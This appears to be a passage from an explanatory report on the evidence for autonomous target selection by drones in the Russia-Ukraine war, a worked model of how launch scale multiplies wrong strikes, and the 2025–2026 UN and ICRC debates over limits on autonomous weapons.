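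The drones' targets would be better evidence, because a moving lorry would be hard to hit with coordinates alone. The Kharkiv strike fits either explanation, since it hit a building in an industrial area. Beskrestnov said that V2Us had attacked groups of people at a market, which could mean that the software picked out a crowd, or that someone had entered the market's location. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* said in June 2025 that it was unclear what the V2U's developers had trained it to attack. Software can learn to recognise tanks and howitzers fairly easily, but both armies rely on civilian vehicles for much of their transport.

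Russia seems to have tried both remote control and full independence for the V2U, perhaps at the same time, rather than simply progressing from one to the other. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Integrates Chinese Mesh Modems Into V2U Strike Drones* relays Beskrestnov's report of 26 February 2026 that the V2U again had a modem, of a type Russia uses on several other drones. Mesh modems pass messages from drone to drone and can also carry an operator's commands.

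### CSIS against CSIS

In March 2025 CSIS wrote that autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield" in Ukraine. In April 2026 CSIS judged in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that Russia had "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat", citing V2U drones that had no communications link to an operator.

The two statements conflict less than they seem to. The earlier study came out a month after the V2U's first known use and three months before Ukrainian intelligence publicly described the drone. It covered Ukraine's own weapons and drew on Ukrainian and American interviews. It also defined autonomy strictly, as the ability to reach goals with little supervision in complex, unpredictable surroundings. A crude drone that dives at the first truck-shaped object on a road would not meet that definition but would still be an autonomous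 weapon under the American directive. CSIS's later "likely" is about right for the V2U. Its hardware can support autonomous attacks, and without a link no human can approve a strike in flight, but the published evidence does not show that the software selects the targets.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small winged Russian drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. The investigators' first clue was that it had no antennas. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that they then found a commercial minicomputer with unencrypted, readable recognition software. This software is better evidence than the V2U's empty modem slot, because readable code can show which kinds of object the drone is programmed to detect.

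The drone crashed into a wall and its debris killed the three people, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian summary of reporting by The New York Times. Its target was probably the propane tanks, according to International Business Times, but it never reached them, so the point of impact cannot confirm this. The target is an inference, presumably based on the direction of flight and the objects the software had been trained to recognise. Tu.no also attributes the whole finding to Ukraine, which is a party to the war.

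How to classify the strike depends on what the crew chose. If they chose this petrol station and left only the aim point to the software, the drone did roughly what a guided missile does when it aims for the middle of a ship. If they gave it a neighbourhood and a list of acceptable objects, the drone selected the target under both definitions. Reports that people sent it to the "general vicinity" fit either case. The code might show which case occurred if it records how far from the programmed point the drone was allowed to search, but nobody has published that.

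TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* describes a similar find, a Russian Molniya drone with a camera and a computer but no visible control antenna. Ukrainian specialists believe it may navigate and pick targets without a person. Inferring autonomy from missing parts has the same limits here as it does for the V2U.

### The record in late 2026

Experts told the BBC in May 2026 that the Hornet, a drone Ukraine uses, can identify and track targets by itself after launch towards an area (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). A Janes analyst described Ukraine launching hundreds of loitering munitions towards a general area more than 100 miles away, where AI directs them onto military targets as they find them. Three months later, Zhluktenko said the Hornet lets an operator lock on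 to a target before the software completes the attack. He said that all systems then on the battlefield largely had a human in the loop.

The BBC's experts may have described what the Hornet can do, while Zhluktenko may have described how units usually fly it. Or the software may find and mark possible targets, and an operator watching by satellite picks one. "Largely" also allows for exceptions, such as the drone that Fedorov said had chosen its own target in Crimea.

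According to tportal's *Upozorenje iz Ukrajine o opasnom oružju*, Beskrestnov said in June 2026 that Russia and Ukraine were both already using terminal guidance, even on fixed-wing drones, where it is harder to build. He said both were also in the early stages of combat-testing AI that selects the target and decides to attack. Beskrestnov has an interest in warning about Russian drones, but he said the same of Ukraine's.

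Evidence from later in the year does not go much further. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reported that in September a Swedish drone with NATO backing chose and bombed a target, though it relied on a map that people had drawn. That would be automated choice within human limits. In the same month McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, wrote that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield, but that it was plausible for hundreds to thousands of them to operate at once within a few years. In November Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* distinguished the weapons Russia already uses, which lock on automatically and keep homing after the link fails, from drones and cruise missiles that search for and choose targets. For the second group it relied on Ukrainian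 intelligence. President Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027, as Kakissis (2026) reported for NPR in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*.

By the end of 2026, there is little dispute that terminal guidance belongs in the "used" grade. Drones' camera software has probably chosen targets in combat, on a small scale, but the public evidence for any single attack still depends on claims by one of the two armies.

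### Uncrewed does not mean autonomous

People still steer most of Ukraine's ground robots remotely, so the more than 22,000 missions the robots reportedly completed in early 2026 are little evidence of growth in autonomous weapons. In December 2024, dozens of ground robots and small drones attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi without infantry. Some had machine guns and others cleared mines, but operators controlled the machines throughout. CSIS found that Ukrainian companies had hardly begun to explore autonomous navigation for ground vehicles.

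Part of the confusion comes from vocabulary. Ukraine has no legal definition of an autonomous weapon, and according to CSIS its armed forces use "autonomous systems" and "unmanned systems" interchangeably. A Ukrainian official who announces thousands of autonomous missions may therefore mean only that nobody was on board. Crewed ships can also carry autonomous weapons, such as the Phalanx gun, which can select and shoot at missiles by itself.

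Uncrewed combat aircraft are a harder case because they automate far more than the robots do. The US Navy's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme is developing uncrewed aircraft that may one day use the camera-based landing software. Such an aircraft could take off, fly its mission and land without a pilot, yet still fire only when someone approves. In December 2025 an Australian MQ-28 Ghost Bat shot down a target drone with a missile. Boeing, which makes the aircraft, says it received authorisation from a crewed radar plane before firing. The test used a known target in prepared airspace, and the communications link worked. Designers would have to decide in advance whether the aircraft should hold its fire or choose a target itself if an enemy jammed the link before the crew had marked one.

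## What the growth does to one human decision, and the limits proposed

An officer who launches an autonomous weapon makes one decision, and every attack that follows depends on it. Critics think that growth in these weapons' capabilities makes that decision cover too much. Their argument runs as follows:

1. More time, a larger area, more types of target and more weapons allow more attacks for each decision to launch.
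2. The person who launches therefore knows less about what the weapons will strike, when and where.
3. The law of armed conflict requires that knowledge, and so does holding anyone responsible for a bad strike.
4. Growth in capability therefore erodes human control, even if no army ever decides to give control up.

The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported the ICRC's point that an autonomous weapon can be unpredictable, unlike a bullet, which follows a distinct and predictable path. At UN talks recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Ireland's delegate said that the longer a system operates in space and time, the more the operator's assessment of the target degrades.

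### Ten weapons on one order

Invented figures can show how far growth raises the number of wrong attacks. In the earlier example, software picked out 8 enemy trucks and 5 civilian lorries in 1,000 square kilometres. A trigger is anything that matches the target profile, so there were 0.008 correct and 0.005 wrong triggers per square kilometre. Suppose the triggers are scattered at random, nobody approves the strikes, and each weapon is a loitering munition that dives at the first trigger it meets.

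An army used to launch one munition that searched 50 square kilometres. It now launches ten on a single order, and each searches a separate area of 200 square kilometres. The expected number of wrong strikes is

n × w/(c + w) × (1 − e^(−(c + w)a))

where n is the number of munitions, a the area each one searches, and c and w the correct and wrong triggers per square kilometre. The fraction is the chance that the first trigger a munition meets is a wrong one, and the last factor is the chance that it meets any trigger at all. The single munition has a 48 per cent chance of meeting a trigger, and 5 in 13 triggers are wrong, so it makes 0.18 wrong strikes on average. Each of the ten has a 93 per cent chance, which gives 0.36 wrong strikes per munition and 3.6 in total.

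The area searched grew 40 times, but wrong strikes grew only about 19 times because each munition can strike only once. Searching four times as much ground nearly doubles a munition's wrong strikes, which can't average more than 5/13, or 0.38, however long it flies. Launching ten times as many munitions multiplies wrong strikes by ten, so for single-use weapons, growth in numbers matters more than growth in endurance. A reusable drone that struck at every trigger and never ran out of missiles would go from 0.25 wrong strikes over 50 square kilometres to 10 over 2,000, a fortyfold increase.

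| Case | Correct strikes | Wrong strikes |
|---|---|---|
| One munition, 50 km² | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| Ten munitions, 50 km² each | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| Ten munitions, 200 km² each | 5.7 | 3.6 |
| The same ten, with a second type of target | 4.4 | 5.5 |
| The same ten, with careful approval of each strike | 7.7 | 0.5 |
| The same ten, with hurried approval | 6.1 | 3.0 |
| The same ten, over a nearly empty sea | 8.0 | 0.05 |

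Many civilian vehicles resemble the second type of target. It adds 0.004 correct triggers and 0.010 wrong ones per square kilometre. The number of correct strikes falls because more munitions destroy themselves hitting the wrong vehicle before they reach a correct target.

Careful approval means that a person refuses nine in ten wrong triggers and no correct ones, and that the munition keeps searching after a refusal. This cuts wrong strikes by more than four fifths and destroys more trucks, but it requires people to make about a dozen more decisions after the launch. The table is based on the assumption that lookalikes are a hundred times scarcer at sea, which almost eliminates wrong strikes there. If there were no lookalikes, wrong strikes would not occur, however large the search area.

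The claim that growth multiplies errors per decision therefore holds only for weapons that attack without approval in places with many lookalikes. The munitions hit five lorries for every eight trucks in both the small launch and the large one. An army using the older munition would need about 19 launches on average to destroy 5.7 trucks, and would make the same 3.6 wrong strikes. But its commander could stop after seeing the results of the first few launches, while a commander who has sent ten munitions at once may learn of the first mistake only after the others have struck.

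### What a commander has to know

Growth also changes what the commander can foresee. The chance of at least one wrong strike rises from 18 per cent with the single munition to almost 99 per cent with the ten. The larger attack is more predictable in one respect, because the commander can be about 96 per cent confident that between one and six of the strikes will be wrong. But nobody can predict which lorries the munitions will hit, or where in an area of 2,000 square kilometres they will hit them.

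Whether this is enough depends on the legal rule. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Applying that rule requires a forecast, so a good estimate of the number of wrong strikes helps. The critics' argument is stronger on the duty to verify targets, because an army can't use a forecast of 3.6 mistakes to verify that any particular lorry is a military target. Their opponents can reply that the law requires only what is feasible, but an army that could have had someone check each target will find it hard to argue that doing so was not feasible.

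The forecast is also less reliable than it looks, because it treats the ten munitions as independent. They run the same software, so if fog or an unfamiliar model of lorry causes an error in one, it will probably cause the same error in the others. The average could stay at 3.6 while the chance of eight or nine wrong strikes became much higher. Ireland's point about time also applies, because the forecast assumes the enemy trucks are still in the district when the munitions arrive.

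It can also be unclear who is responsible for a wrong strike. According to ThePrint, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the UN expert group, said in March 2026 that some people want new rules to close supposed accountability gaps in existing law, which places obligations on states and individuals, not machines. A commander who expects several wrong strikes and launches anyway is an obvious person to blame. The gap appears when no one could have foreseen the strike, because war crimes generally require some form of intent or knowledge. In that case, perhaps no individual is responsible, though the state may still be.

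### Better sensors, artillery and hurried approval

Defenders of autonomous weapons expect better sensors and software to reduce errors faster than growth adds them. Russia told other governments in September 2026 that these weapons have big advantages and can significantly reduce the harm that humanitarian law exists to limit, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. If improvements cut wrong triggers to a tenth, the ten munitions would make 0.5 wrong strikes without anyone's approval, as few as with a careful operator. They would hit 16 trucks for every lorry, compared with 1.6 for the old munition.

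Critics can answer that 0.5 is still more than the 0.18 of the single older munition. To bring the total back to that level, the software would have to make about 27 times fewer false matches. No independent test of the drones used in Ukraine shows such an improvement. The two sides partly judge the munition by different standards. Someone who wants the fewest civilian deaths for a given military result should welcome the better munition if its error rate stays as low where the army uses it, while someone who thinks a person should choose each target will object to it even if it makes no errors.

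Another objection is that commanders have always used weapons with uncertain effects. An officer who orders artillery fire at a tree line doesn't know which soldiers the shells will hit, and some shells will miss the trees. The critics reply that artillery errors scatter around a point that someone chose. The shells land within a minute or two, so an officer who checks the surroundings beforehand can see most of what is at risk. An autonomous weapon can err wherever something resembles a target, which may be 10 kilometres from anything the officer has looked at.

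This reply is weaker when the search area is small. A munition that may attack only inside one square kilometre for five minutes could be as predictable as an artillery barrage. The comparison with artillery is a weak defence of wide-ranging autonomous weapons, but it is also a reason to limit the area and time in which autonomous weapons may attack rather than ban them all.

The objection about human approval is harder to answer. An operator may approve almost everything the software proposes, a tendency called automation bias, so approval may be a weaker safeguard than critics often assume when they warn that growth threatens it. In the table, an operator who refuses only one wrong trigger in five reduces the wrong strikes from 3.6 to 3.0. Conn et al. (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, write that AI which only advises people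 may not count as an autonomous weapon because humans remain in charge, yet its use may lead to a significant increase in civilian deaths. They warn that a focus on lethal autonomous weapons could cause people to overlook such systems.

How serious this is depends on the pace of the attack. If ten munitions search for up to two hours, an operator making a dozen decisions has several minutes for each. If ten drones reach a column of vehicles together and must strike within 30 seconds, a lone operator has three seconds per drone. More operators or fewer drones would allow more time for each decision, so nominal approval is a reason to limit how many attacks one person handles, but a poor reason to remove the person. Still, the objection shows that a rule requiring someone to press a button would not by itself guarantee control.

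### The proposed limits

The main proposals accept that a person can control a weapon partly by limiting it in advance. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by SIPRI and the ICRC, sets this out and groups the measures into three kinds. Controls on the weapon include restricting its target types, its operating time and the area it covers. Controls on its surroundings keep civilians out, for instance with barriers and warnings. Controls on how people and the machine work together let people supervise the weapon and intervene.

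These measures act on different parts of the calculation. A shorter flight or a smaller zone reduces a, the area each munition searches. Keeping civilians out reduces w, the density of wrong triggers, and supervision stops some triggers from becoming strikes. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues argue that the right combination depends on the circumstances. A ship's gun that fires at missiles over open water needs a different mix from a munition searching farmland.

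The ICRC goes further and wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposes limits on targets, duration, area and scale of use, along with human supervision and a way to switch the weapon off in time. It also wants armies to use them only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. In an August working paper, the ICRC (2026) asked states to include in any treaty both the ban on targeting people and a rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature.

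That restriction would rule out the munitions in the example if their target profile were "lorry", because lorries become military only through use. It would still allow a profile for tanks. Some armies would presumably object that lorries are worth attacking because they carry most of an enemy's supplies. The ban on targeting people would also exclude lawful targets, since enemy soldiers can usually be attacked lawfully, and a munition that destroys a tank kills its crew anyway. The ICRC's case rests on the difference between a tank and a person as the trigger for a strike. A tank stays a military object whatever its crew does, but a soldier who has surrendered or is badly wounded is no longer a lawful target, and a sensor may not register that change.

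The next table compares the ICRC's proposals with American policy and a UN draft from December 2025. The draft appears in the *Rolling text* (2025) of the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS).

| What has grown | ICRC proposal | American directive of 2023 | UN draft of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A limit | The weapon must finish within the time its users intend, or else stop or ask the operator | A limit |
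| Area | A limit | The same rule, for the intended area | A limit, and a defined perimeter |
| Target types | Only objects military by nature, never people | No general list | A limit, and only military objects |
| Numbers | A limit on the scale of use | No general limit | A limit on how many attacks the weapons make by themselves |
| Tasks without a person | Supervision, with time to intervene | Appropriate human judgement | Human judgement and control that suit the context |

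None of the three sets a limit in hours or square kilometres, although the Hague Convention of 1907 limited drifting mines to one hour. A fixed number would be easier to check, but two hours over an empty sea carry much less risk than two hours over a suburb. Leaving the limit to the context, however, lets each army judge for itself what the context allows.

The draft's limit on numbers also has a possible loophole. If it applied to each weapon separately, a limit of one attack would not restrict the ten munitions, because each strikes only once. To close the loophole, the limit would have to cover everything launched on one order. The draft describes the limit as part of the "scale of the operation", which fits that reading, but a treaty would need to make this explicit.

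### American policy

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each strike. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding to launch a particular weapon in a particular place, with limits that suit the situation. Senior officials must also approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, and testers must check that the weapons work as expected against opponents who adapt.

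Supporters of this policy think one fixed level of human involvement would not suit every weapon. A rule strict enough for a munition over a town could leave a warship unable to stop a missile in time. Critics object that "appropriate" sets no minimum, so outsiders cannot tell when an army has too little human involvement. The directive binds only the Pentagon, and the pending update may change its wording.

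The United States also argues that risk depends on both the kind of weapon and how an army uses it. An American statement, *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), gives the example of a tank-hunting missile that is classified differently depending on whether the operator has picked a particular tank. This supports limits on use, and it fits the calculation, in which the same munition makes almost no errors at sea and many on land. Critics can accept this and still want rules about design, because a weapon without a timer, a boundary or an off switch gives its user few ways to limit it.

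### What the UN experts agreed in September 2026

The expert group meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. Ideas for limiting these weapons in advance had circulated there for years. In 2021, according to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work*, the group considered a rule requiring a human operator or commander to exercise judgement over the operational context, partly through constraints on the weapon.

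The draft of December 2025 contained the limits in the table. It would also have prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. States were to make sure a weapon could not significantly change its own mission settings without human intervention, and to reduce automation bias.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on the night of 4 to 5 September 2026, after late changes. Austria complained a week later that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs, so the December limits may not have survived in the final version. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists some of the cuts, which removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, ethics, and design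 and development. Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text.

The loss of "predictability" bears directly on the critics' argument, although part of the idea remains. In den Bosch told governments that the measures for reducing risk rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. The text also affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. According to *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the text is not binding, and Washington had sought flexibility on human judgement.

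Much of the last week was spent on the description of an autonomous weapon. In den Bosch explained, in a United Nations transcript, that it depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. On that reading, the description would seem to cover a loitering munition with an autonomous mode even if its crew normally approves each strike. Much like the American directive, the description excludes attacks on a "specific group of targets" that people have determined, but covers weapons that are given only a class of target.

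Bangladesh wanted the text to say "group of specific targets" instead of "specific group". Its delegate argued that this would make clear that a person had determined every target in the group, while "specific group" could let the weapon pick individual targets from a broader category. Ireland saw a loophole for weapons that search for a long time, and supported a Brazilian proposal to refer to the time and circumstances of the attack. The chair's explanation covers who must choose the group but not how long before the attack they may choose it. The tank formation from the first section, which scatters before the drones arrive, therefore remains a difficult case.

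Governments already interpret the agreed wording on control differently. Italy said that people can exercise judgement and control directly or indirectly. If indirect control includes setting limits before launch, the ten munitions could be under human control throughout their flight, and the dispute would be about how strict the limits must be. Türkiye stated for the record that the references to control create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. France listed questions the experts still had to work on, including how far a weapon may change its own mission settings and how states should test it.

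### Geneva, November 2026

The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 November for a review conference, held every five years. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, asked them to start a one-year negotiation on a new protocol. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations.

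The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument and will then recommend its legal form, which may or may not be a binding protocol. Members settled on "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible, Anews reported. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down.

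Around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach, according to Khaama Press, which relayed Reuters. Most of what is on record about governments' reasons comes from their meeting in September:

- Russia considers existing law fully applicable and sees no convincing argument for further restrictions. It accepts that human control matters but wants each state to decide the form it takes.
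- The United States praised the September text and said that the experts needed more time to work out how existing law applies. It asked for several years of work with more sessions, and for states to share their practices voluntarily.
- China supports developing rules within the convention and wanted a next mandate that every member could accept.
- India called the agreed elements a strong foundation. It wanted deliberations to continue without stigmatising new technology or impeding legitimate research.
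- Britain wanted further work grounded in existing humanitarian law and a new mandate with broad support.
- France was willing to negotiate an instrument that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates others, but also to accept a different mandate if that would bring consensus.
- Austria wanted negotiations at once and said that another round of deliberation would not settle anything.
- Switzerland seeks a binding instrument and is open to combining it with political commitments.

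Russia and the United States oppose a binding treaty, but both endorse human control in some form. They differ from Austria over who decides how much control is enough. A state that expects to fight a well-armed enemy may also fear that it would keep to a treaty while its enemy broke it, especially since inspectors could not easily tell from a weapon's hardware whether it needs a person's approval. Bangladesh used security to argue the opposite, saying that states restrain weapons when doing so makes them safer, and that delay could let technology overtake what the experts had agreed.

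Support is wider in the UN General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) records that in December 2024 the Assembly adopted one on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it. In October 2026, 163 states in one of the Assembly's committees backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. That is more than the roughly 100 states that wanted binding rules in Geneva, perhaps because an "instrument" need not be binding.

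Stop Killer Robots had named the Assembly as a possible forum for negotiations if the convention's members could not agree, according to Anews. South Africa wanted a negotiating mandate but warned against moving the talks elsewhere, and South Korea stressed the need to include all major states. Governments negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines outside the convention. Most countries joined that ban, but the United States, Russia and China did not, and several European states on or near Russia's border have since left it.
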